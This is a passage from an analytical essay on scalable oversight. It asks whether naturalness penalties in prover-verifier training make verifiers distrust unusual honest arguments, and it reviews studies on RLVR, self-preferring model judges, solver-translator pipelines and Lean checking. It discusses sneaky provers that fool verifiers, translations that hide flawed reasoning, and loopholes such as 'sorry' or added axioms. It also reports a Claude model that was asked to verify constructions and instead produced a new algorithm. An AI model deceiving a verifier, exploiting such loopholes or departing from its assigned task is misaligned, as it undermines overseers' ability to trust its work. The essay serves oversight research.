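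Wu and colleagues also found that training made other models' reasoning more surprising to the trained model. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL's base model nor its trained model had solved, reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 8.76 under the base model and 14.91 under the trained one. The increase is 0.53 nats per token, or about 320 nats over 600 tokens, though differences in format account for some of it. If a designer then used the trained model as the new reference model, the penalty on unfamiliar styles of argument could increase. Replacing the reference model lets a prover move further from the original one, but each replacement may also narrow what counts as natural.

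### Can training reach what the base model could not?

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a similar view to Wu and colleagues, arguing that without an outside source of exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model's distribution already contains. It recommends treating problems differently depending on their difficulty, because easy ones benefit from concentrating on the best solution, while those at the edge of a model's ability need variety.

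Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new. They found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

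When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than the base model did. Their setup gives a wrong solution a reward of −1, so training can make failed approaches less likely even before any attempt succeeds, and the freed probability goes to other approaches. That should help the model find moderately rare arguments. But if an argument has a probability of e⁻³⁰, training would have to move probability away from nearly everything else the model might write before the argument had a realistic chance of appearing.

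A model may also learn to find a rare argument by practicing the argument's individual steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models only on single operations in four artificial algebra systems, one of them based on Rubik's Cube, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. After training, the models could solve chains they could not solve before, and their accuracy on a chain closely followed the product of their accuracies on its steps. By that rule, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time would complete the chain about once in 400 attempts, and raising its accuracy to 70% per step would increase that to about once in six.

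The surprise of the correct chain falls from 6.0 nats to 1.8, even though training never rewarded the whole chain. The same improvement per step would bring a chain of 25 similarly familiar steps from 30 nats to about 9, so a prover could find it in a few thousand attempts. But it wouldn't make an argument easier to find if all 30 nats came from one new idea, unless that idea also turned up in easier problems.

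*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar middle position as the current consensus, which is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. The machine-found proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can reach arguments nobody had written, so closeness to human text does not entirely prevent them from doing so.

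### How far useful training moves a model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the token choices that make a trained model better. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used its trained version's choice wherever the two models ranked different next tokens highest. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination solved 18.4% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model.

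Many of the gains came from doing things at the right time. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's solutions, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Three quarters of the replacements in the hardest successful cases were ordinary changes of wording.

The combination also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A prover can therefore benefit from the decisions that training teaches while losing less variety than usual, but this requires running two models at once.

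The same experiment can be used to estimate how large the KL penalty on useful changes can be. Solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. The base model gave a different token a higher probability each time, so the chosen token's probability can't have been above one half. Each replacement therefore adds at least 0.69 nats to the divergence from the base model, for a total of at least 170 nats per solution. If a correct answer earned 1 point, the improvement of 8.4 percentage points would add 0.084 to the average reward, which would exceed the penalty only if β were below 0.0005.

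In theory, a much smaller departure would be enough. For a problem that the base model solves once in ten attempts, a prover that kept to the base model's own correct solutions would depart by just 2.3 nats. Real training also changes habits that have little to do with correctness. For example, the trained model began its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem". Such habits add to the departure, so a penalty that would barely affect the ideal prover may constrain a real one. The earlier formula can therefore underestimate how much a penalty hinders learning in practice.

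### Chess and Go players that stay close to people

Older work on games seems to support staying somewhat close to human behavior. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with models that imitate human players and let them look ahead before choosing a move. A setting controlled how close their play stayed to the imitation model (the anchor). The table shows how often the system predicted the move a person actually made. The chess figures are for players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go figures are for professionals.

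| Strength of anchoring | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

The systems predicted human moves best with moderate anchoring, which also made them much stronger. At some settings that improved prediction, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation model. With the weakest anchoring, they predicted human moves worse than the imitation model did.

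This leaves open what happens above human level. The imitation models were weaker than the people they imitated, and the chess model was hundreds of rating points below its targets. People plan ahead, so letting the model plan ahead made it both more like them and stronger. Once a system plays as well as the people it imitates, it can improve further only by choosing moves they would not have chosen, so staying close to them starts to limit its strength. Jacob and colleagues did not test their systems against people.

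Their chess and Go systems also used the reversed form of the KL divergence, which is more lenient toward unfamiliar moves. For the board game Diplomacy, they used the usual form, and the system predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation while playing much better. That experiment has the same limit, because the task was again to catch up with human players.

### Coefficients in current use

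KL penalties have become much less common in reasoning training. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the divergence and had a controller adjust the penalty's coefficient to meet it. Lambert says in his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers later returned to small fixed coefficients, and that many training recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. The recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 don't include one. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty while developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out.

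Some training programs still use a penalty. Lambert mentions a fixed coefficient of 0.05 in open-instruct, a collection of open training code. If that coefficient works like β, it is high enough to suppress the honest argument in the earlier worked example. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* applied its coefficient of 0.001 to both the model that solves the problems and the models that rewrite solutions.

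A penalty coefficient as small as 0.001 will rarely stop a prover from giving a correct argument it has already found, if the verifier scores that argument clearly higher than the alternatives. If a prover trained with a penalty this small, or with none, never gives unusual arguments, it probably never found them or the verifier didn't reward them.

Removing the penalty doesn't remove every limit on which arguments a prover finds, though. Lambert cites research which found that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on policies close to the original model among those that solve a new task well. This happens because the model learns from its own outputs. A designer who wants more unusual arguments therefore has to help the prover find them, for example by giving it solutions from other sources or practice on the individual steps.

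Developers can drop the penalty in reasoning training partly because a program checks the answers, and Lambert notes that such rewards are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. Scalable oversight must often rely on weak, learned verifiers instead, so its designers have more reason to bring back the penalty and make it strong. At β = 0.05, the reward gap of 0.2 from the earlier example with a weaker verifier offsets the penalty on only 4 extra nats, so even a mildly unusual honest argument could lose.

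## How verification can come to favor familiar reasoning

Even when a prover has found an unusual honest argument, the verifier may not give it a fair hearing. The third premise is that a naturalness penalty leads verification to favor familiar reasoning. This could happen by three routes:

1. Unusual honest arguments never reach the verifier, because a filter discards them or the prover has learned not to give them.
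2. The verifier trains only on familiar arguments, so it misjudges unusual ones when they do appear.
3. The verifier does train on unusual arguments, but most of them are false, so it learns that unusual means wrong.

If a filter discards unfamiliar arguments before they reach the verifier, the verifier itself may be unbiased, and removing the filter would solve the problem immediately. But while the filter is in place, nobody finds out how many of the discarded arguments were correct.

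A lack of practice can cause errors in either direction. A verifier that has never met a certain notation might reject a valid proof for using it, or accept a flawed one because it can't find the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, finds that language-model verifiers lean toward accepting. On one set of mathematics problems, it reports 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. But it also describes a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that would look excellent in a test of soundness alone because it accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses, even though it rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

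The third route does the most lasting damage, because the verifier still favors familiar reasoning after the filter is removed. A KL penalty can produce this bias even when it applies equally to both provers. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.05, and a question has a familiar correct argument that the verifier scores at 0.9 and a familiar false one that it scores at 0.1. The helpful prover can gain at most 0.1 by switching to an unusual argument, which offsets the penalty on 2 extra nats. The sneaky prover can gain up to 0.9, which offsets the penalty on 18. Most of the unusual arguments in the verifier's next training set would then come from the sneaky prover. Giving unusual arguments low scores would be justified on questions like this one, but not on questions that have no familiar correct argument.

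### A reward that may have taught the verifier a false cue

Kirchner and colleagues' main reward for their provers put convincingness first. They ran into a related problem when they tried an alternative, which they call correctness-gated. It gives a helpful prover the verifier's score for a correct solution and a fixed −2 for an incorrect one. A sneaky prover gets the verifier's score for an incorrect solution and −2 for a correct one. Since −2 is lower than practically any verifier score, a solution that fits the prover's role almost always earns more than one that doesn't.

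This reward is closer to the one in their theory of the game, but it worked less well. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, as intended, but its solutions became convincing more slowly. The number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier fell from the first round to the third and rose again only from the fifth. If the verifier had been getting more robust, that number should have risen every round.

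The team suspects that the two provers quickly settled into distinct styles. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so a verifier could do well in training by recognizing each prover's style without learning to check the mathematics.

To test how distinct the provers' styles were, the team trained a very small model to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. With the main reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. The provers remained easy to tell apart in all rounds with the correctness-gated reward.

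A likely reason for the difference is that the main reward gives the sneaky prover nothing for an unconvincing solution, so it has to copy whatever style the verifier rates as convincing. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover still gets more reward for a wrong answer in a recognizable style than for a right answer.

This result shows that a false cue was available, but not that the verifier relied on it. The team also says it may not have found the best settings for this reward. The result also doesn't tie the cue to unfamiliarity. If the sneaky prover had been the more fluent of the two, the verifier could have learned to distrust fluent text. The small KL penalty in these runs pulled both provers toward the same starting style but didn't keep them from diverging.

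### The same filter on two kinds of question

A lesson learned from ordinary questions can fail on harder ones. For example, suppose provers submit 500 honest and 500 false arguments on ordinary questions, and the same numbers on questions beyond human competence. A naturalness filter then discards the arguments to which the reference model assigns too low a probability.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions beyond human competence |
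|---|---|---|
| Honest arguments that pass | 475 of 500 (95%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| False arguments that pass | 200 of 500 (40%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Honest share of what passes | 70% | 22% |
| Honest share of what the filter discards | 8% | 73% |

Half of the arguments were honest before filtering, so the filter raises the share of honest arguments by 20 percentage points on ordinary questions and lowers it by 28 on the others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this kind of difference "verifier gain". It is positive whenever honest arguments pass more often than false ones, whatever the starting mixture.

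False arguments can easily pass verification because they can look ordinary. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, reports that their mathematics fails mainly by being fluent, plausible and wrong. It cites a test in which the strongest model "proved" the false theorems it was given about 29% of the time. An honest argument on the same question, however, may need a step that people rarely take.

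The outcome in the right-hand column isn't inevitable, though. Experts found the neuroscience test by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues hard, but the real finding was usually the more probable one, so a filter favoring probable findings would have helped.

The bottom row shows what a verifier would learn if it trained on the discarded arguments too. On ordinary questions, 92% of those arguments are false. If one question in ten is beyond human competence, the overall figure is still 82%. A verifier that learned to distrust unusual arguments would therefore look accurate overall, but it would be wrong about most of the unusual arguments on the hardest questions.

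### Do model judges already prefer familiar text?

Several groups have tested whether language models that judge answers prefer text they find easy to predict. None of these studies varied a naturalness penalty, so they measure the judges' existing bias, which a penalty might increase.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared two chatbots' responses. Eight language models made the same comparisons, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

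To find out why, they grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with people's. Most of the judges favored the lower-perplexity response, and four of the six they tested this way did so clearly more than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether the response was their own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-preference is mainly a preference for the familiar. However, they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias. They also used human taste in open-ended conversation as their standard, so a judge could depart from it without being wrong.

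Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated familiarity from quality more carefully in *Who Judges Matters*. They had judges from four families of open models compare answers from smaller or larger members of the same families, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. A judge might support its own family more than the others because that family writes better answers, so the team took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from different judges. This showed a bias of 7.6 percentage points in both the Qwen and Yi judges, and an average of 6.7 over all four families. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others had shown a large bias in the Qwen judge and none in the Yi judge.

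Answers from a judge's own model family were easier for it to predict, by 0.69 nats per token. This difference is larger than any of the gaps Zhang and Evans found between surprising and unsurprising papers, so ordinary differences in style between models can outweigh novelty. When the team added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, though a significant part remained. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference.

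*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also finds that perplexity explains only part of judges' biases. The study used programming problems with tests that settle whether the code works, and counted how often a judge wrongly said that code passed a test it had failed. Among the outputs that nine open models found easiest to predict, the models made this mistake 1.48 times as often for their own code as for code from unrelated models. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should have been close to 1. Whether a judge recognized its own code mattered more. The ratio was 1.88 for code the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it didn't identify.

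In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how judges treat a correct answer in a less familiar language, which is closer to an unusual honest argument. They used exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges, instructed to ignore language, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer whether or not it was correct.

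Perplexity again explained only part of this. Its correlation with the judges' preferences was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9–16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge the team examined most closely still tended to favor English over Chinese, and the unexplained part of its bias was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. A perplexity score would therefore miss much of the disadvantage an unfamiliar form of argument can face.

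### Accepting familiar mistakes

A verifier that prefers familiar reasoning can also miss familiar errors. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model solved problems and judged other models' solutions. In one experiment with 12 of the models, verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. The team found the same pattern when they measured similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, after adjusting for the fact that some solvers' text is easier for every model to predict.

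Lu and colleagues see this as a bias toward solutions like the verifier's own. Shared mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a verifier is unlikely to spot an error it would have made itself. Either way, the result is about verifiers accepting false arguments, not rejecting honest ones. Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, and for the strongest model families, verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families. An unfamiliar style therefore doesn't always handicap an honest prover, and a verifier from a different family may judge its arguments better.

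A naturalness penalty could increase false acceptances if the reference model and the verifier come from the same family, because it would push the prover toward text that resembles the verifier's own. Lu and colleagues found the most false acceptances on such text.

### Evidence against a general bias

Two other studies found no such preference after controlling for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having models choose from a shared list of 200 story elements. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the source 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But after adjusting for quality and for how strict or lenient each judge was, the study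 found that models preferred their own selections by an average of only 0.003 points. This average excludes two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

Judges did score a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was their own than when told it came from another language model, no matter who had made it. This suggests that judges may be less biased against unfamiliar ideas than against unfamiliar wording or an unfamiliar author. But choosing elements for a story is very different from judging a proof, and there was no correct selection.

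*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared model judges' scores with human scores for answers from three model families. No family had a significant advantage with its own judge, and the largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the judges gave their verdicts. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers side by side than when they assessed one at a time. The studies by Wataoka and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues both used side-by-side comparisons, while the two studies that found no preference scored each answer separately. Most prover-verifier games also score one argument at a time, so the bias there may be smaller than the side-by-side studies suggest.

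Chae and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling which answer is better. If that is right, most of the apparent bias comes from judges' limited ability on hard questions. Unusual honest arguments could still lose, but the remedy would be a more capable verifier, and weakening the naturalness penalty would do little to help.

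### Valid proofs in an unexpected form

Verifiers sometimes reject correct mathematics because it isn't in the expected form. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) collects cases in which a model rejected a proof that experts had approved. In one, the proof built a standard family of sets, the Borel sets, from closed intervals. The verifier rejected it for not using open intervals, although both choices give the same family. In another, the verifier rejected a valid argument about stability for using a standard approximation without rederiving it.

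Neither proof was beyond human competence, or even very unusual. If such small departures can cause a rejection, larger ones probably can too. But two examples don't show how often this happens or whether the verifier's training caused it.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. Ordinary model verifiers repeatedly accepted invalid proofs that looked rigorous and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A system that checked each step separately found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It did not confirm the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. It confirmed one of these once the researchers supplied the original problem's conditions and a reference solution. The sample is small, but it suggests that some rejections come from missing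 context rather than from how natural the proof sounds.

### When doubt is sound inference

Some of a verifier's apparent bias toward familiar reasoning may be justified. Mathematicians are slow to read a stranger's proof of a famous conjecture because nearly all such proofs are wrong. If unfamiliar arguments are usually false, a verifier that can't check them fully should be less likely to accept them.

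The verifier can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to doubt these arguments. When an argument passes a check, the rule multiplies the odds that it is honest by how many times more often honest arguments pass that check than false ones do. In the filter example, 25 of the discarded arguments on ordinary questions are honest and 300 are false, so the odds are 1 to 12. Suppose the verifier's check passes 80% of honest arguments and 20% of false ones. Passing it raises the odds fourfold, to 1 to 3, so the argument has only a 25% chance of being honest and the verifier should still reject it.

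A better check can overcome the low starting odds. If a check passes 96% of honest arguments and 2% of false ones, passing it raises the odds that an argument is honest 48-fold, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

On questions beyond human competence, the odds that a discarded argument is honest start at 400 to 150, or 8 to 3. Even the weaker check then raises the chance that it is honest to 91%. The verifier should therefore accept an unusual argument that passes this check on these questions, even though it should reject an equally unusual one that passes the same check on the other kind. The base-rate defense justifies doubt only if the verifier uses the base rate for the kind of question the argument addresses.

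Those rates can also change. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested a language model on 200 randomly sampled conjectures, for which it proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the same model approved 80–85% of those from the first two passes and all of those from the third. If these approvals are mostly right, then most of the model's new arguments were correct, and starting odds of 1 to 12 would be badly out of date. But Lu and colleagues found that strong models are especially prone to accept their own wrong answers, so the true rate may be lower.

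Once a verifier scores familiar text higher, a sneaky prover gains by writing it, and familiarity becomes weaker evidence of honesty. In the last round of Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment, the small model could no longer tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. By then, a rule based on style would have been useless, even if it might have worked in the first round.

An argument can also be marked down twice for being unusual, once by the verifier and once by the naturalness penalty. Suppose an honest argument has 10 extra nats of surprise, and its only rival is a familiar false argument that the verifier scores at 0.3. Judged on content alone, the honest argument would score 0.9. At β = 0.05, its penalty is 0.5, so its advantage of 0.6 is enough to win. But if the verifier lowers its score to 0.6 because it is unusual, the advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the honest argument loses. Even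 if the verifier's deduction is justified, it doesn't justify a second one for the same reason.

### Telling a sound prior from a bias

A verifier's doubt about unusual arguments is justified if its estimates match how often those arguments are honest. If it gives each of a set of unusual arguments a 25% chance of being honest, about a quarter of them should be honest. If half are, the verifier is biased against them.

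The test has to cover each kind of question separately. In the filter example with one hard question in ten, a verifier that gave every discarded argument an 18% chance would be right on average but far off on both kinds of question, since the true figures are 8% and 73%. So the verifier needs a way to recognize harder questions and enough examples of them to learn from.

Getting those examples requires letting some unusual arguments past the filter. A designer could pick discarded arguments at random and have each one checked thoroughly. In a sample of 40 from the hard questions, about 29 should turn out to be honest, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that most of the arguments discarded on those questions are honest. The checking is difficult because someone has to establish the truth about questions beyond human competence. One option is to use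 recently solved problems whose solutions neither the verifier nor the reference model has seen.

A designer can also change an argument's form without changing its correctness, as Zhou and colleagues did with translated answers. The correct answer was in English in half of their comparisons, so nothing about the test's base rates could justify a preference for English. Such a test measures how much weight a verifier gives to form. To judge whether that weight is justified in practice, the designer still needs to know how often arguments in each form are correct in practice.

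When we don't know whether an argument is correct, comparing verifiers can help show whether they favor familiar reasoning. An argument's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it. So if several verifiers disagree about an argument, and those that find the text harder to predict doubt it more, the error rate of unusual arguments can't justify all of their doubts. Awuni and colleagues found this pattern when the same answers got more support from verifiers that could predict them more easily. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were worse at catching errors in solutions that resembled their own, which is evidence against the defense that verifiers judge familiar text better because they understand it better.

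Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds the text especially easy to predict. Simple voting helps somewhat. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass failing code when the code was its own. For a majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio on GPT-5's code was 4.2. The judges also shared some errors, including on tests that every model's code had failed. Judges that all learned from similar human text may likewise find the same reasoning familiar, and voting would not correct for that.

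A verifier that turns out to be biased needs training data in which form doesn't predict correctness. Correct and incorrect solutions have to be equally common at each level of surprise, not just overall. Kirchner and colleagues balanced their data overall, but style could still reveal which prover had written a solution. A naturalness penalty makes balancing at each level harder because it removes unusual honest arguments. On the ordinary questions in the filter example, only 25 of the 325 discarded arguments are honest, so a balanced set of unusual arguments could contain at most 50.

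## Can an unusual argument be restated, taught or formally checked?

According to the fourth premise, oversight needs the arguments that a naturalness penalty removes, and could have used them. A defender of the penalty can reply that it only adds effort and length if someone can restate an unusual argument in familiar steps. The defender can add that if nobody can restate it, the verifier couldn't have judged it anyway, so oversight loses nothing.

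Experts have restated at least one very unexpected machine-found result in familiar terms, which supports the defender of naturalness penalties. But a restatement can be too long for a verifier to handle. A verifier can also sometimes check an argument it can't follow, or learn to follow it.

### The price of restating

Under a KL penalty, restating an argument at greater length can raise the total penalty even if each token is closer to ordinary text. For a reward gap of 1, the earlier 600-token argument carries 30 extra nats, or 0.05 per token, and wins at any β below 0.033. Suppose a restatement takes 6,000 tokens and carries only 0.01 extra nats per token. It would do better under a perplexity cut-off, but its total of 60 extra nats doubles the KL penalty, so it wins only if β is below 0.017. A word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues set for their critic would rule out the restatement.

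A bigger problem is that a prover has to find an argument before anyone can restate it, and a penalty during training applies to the first, awkward version. The defender's reply therefore works best if one system finds the argument and another explains it.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution so that a weaker verifier could check it. The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from a model about a fifth of that size. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems.

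| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. In the ordinary game, the legibility tax (the accuracy lost in making solutions legible) was nearly 35 percentage points.

The comparison favors the two-model system, though, because its translator could draw on a worked solution of up to 2,048 tokens, while the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Measuring how much of the gap comes from combining the two jobs would require letting the ordinary prover reason privately first.

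Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is also unclear how much easier the solutions became to check. They observed that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured from round to round. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Legibility improved little in a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third as large.

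Splitting the work between a solver and a translator also changes what a naturalness penalty measures. The translator was trained with a KL penalty toward its starting model. If that model is given the same prompt, it scores the translation with the solver's solution already in its context. An answer it would give once in a million attempts without the solution might then have a probability of 90%, and the answer's surprise would fall from 13.8 nats to 0.1. This resembles scoring an argument given its definitions without scoring the definitions themselves, which would let a dishonest prover put gibberish in them. Here the solver has no reason to do that, because its reward doesn't depend on the verifier.

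But the solver's reward depended on known answers. For a question nobody can answer, a designer would need another source of reward. If it came from the verifier, the solver would have the same incentive as any other prover to exploit the verifier.

### Translations that hide the real grounds

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The translator can replace all of the solver's reasoning and still meet this definition.

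Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of such a replacement in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the wrong factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the right factorization.

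The translation gave a sound answer to whether the statement was true, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether the original argument was sound. This matters if a supervisor uses translated arguments to decide how far to trust the solver on other questions. A solver that reaches right answers by bad reasoning would look reliable until the translator failed to repair one of its arguments.

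When the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for something false. Kim and Lee dealt with this in training by reversing the reward when the solver was wrong, so that the translator lost more reward the further its text scored above the average for that problem. Text that scored below average got a fixed −2 whether the solver was right or wrong. This correction again requires known answers, because without them a designer can't tell when to reverse the reward, and the translator learns to make the solver's mistakes convincing.

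### Two experts restate a refutation

A much harder test of restatement came in October 2026, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that had supported a large part of the theory of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of work had produced only tiny savings, researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

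For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and hidden constants that the paper calls enormous outweigh the saving. But any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September.

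Much of the algorithm they received was familiar. It multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. It builds on a 1982 method by Coppersmith, which uses an algebraic identity due to Schönhage and repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones. The new idea is to skip every smaller multiplication that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with a different set of identities, without success.

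Experts simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and connected it to 3SUM and shortest paths through reductions that Vassilevska Williams and others had already published. They also avoided the field's usual algebraic language so that nonexperts could follow the main argument. This is strong evidence that experts can restate even a result that overturns what most of their field assumed, but it is only one case, and these experts had spent years on closely related problems.

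When restating the result, the researchers left out algorithms with slightly better exponents, which they had obtained while working with Claude, because these were much more complicated. The omission matters little here because any improvement refutes the assumptions. It would matter more if the answer depended on the complicated version.

The search was also far longer than the argument it produced. Under a KL penalty, a training session of that length would have accumulated 16,000 nats even if each token had added only a thousandth of a nat of surprise. The penalty would then have outweighed a reward gap of 1 unless β were below about 0.00006. A designer who relies on later restatement therefore has to exempt the prover's private working from the penalty, as well as its first draft.

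### Proofs whose familiar version is too long

The 3SUM problem also provides an argument that avoids the dilemma. Suppose a prover claims that no three of a million numbers add up to zero. The familiar way to show this is to check, for each pair, that no third number brings the sum to zero, which takes on the order of a trillion steps.

A Merlin–Arthur protocol offers a much quicker way to check the claim. A powerful prover sends a single proof, and a weaker verifier tests it using random choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite such a protocol for 3SUM in which the verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to n, apart from logarithmic factors. A verifier can therefore check the unfamiliar argument even if the familiar one is too long for it to finish.

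The proof in such a protocol is likely to be mostly data for a program to test, and about as hard for a language model to predict as the coefficients in the sum-of-squares proof. If it contained 1,000 three-digit groups that the reference model could predict no better than chance, they would add about 6,900 nats. With a reward gap of 1, the proof would lose at any β above 0.00015.

The argument can be restated in familiar steps here, but the restatement is too long for the verifier to use. If the penalty suppresses the short proof, the verifier is left with no version it can use. A defender who says that the penalty only adds effort and length overlooks this loss.

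### Why a proof checker needs no naturalness

Formal checking lets a verifier accept an argument that nobody has restated or understood. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced the final proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, 2026, and that a Lean version followed the next day. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves can't stay in extreme focus for long. Researchers had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension.

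UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in all dimensions. OpenAI released the model's output directly so that researchers could examine it and prepare an explanation. The formal check therefore came before the explanation. This order may become common, since Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the AI labs' recent papers as almost impossible for humans to understand.

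Lean can check such a proof because its core program uses a fixed set of logical rules to test whether each step follows from what came before. It doesn't estimate how convincing a step is, and it hasn't learned from examples, so strange-looking text doesn't make it less reliable. Gibberish and fluent false proofs both fail because some step doesn't follow.

A proof checker therefore gains almost nothing from the naturalness penalty that protects a learned verifier, and the penalty would exclude correct proofs. A designer still has to close a few loopholes. For example, Lean's keyword "sorry" lets a writer leave a gap in a proof, and a prover could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual standard, which forbids both. These rules apply to particular moves, so they don't penalize a proof for being unusual.

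The dilemma fails for proofs of this kind because a person can have good reason to accept a proof they can't follow in any form, provided they can read the statement it proves.

### What formal checking leaves out

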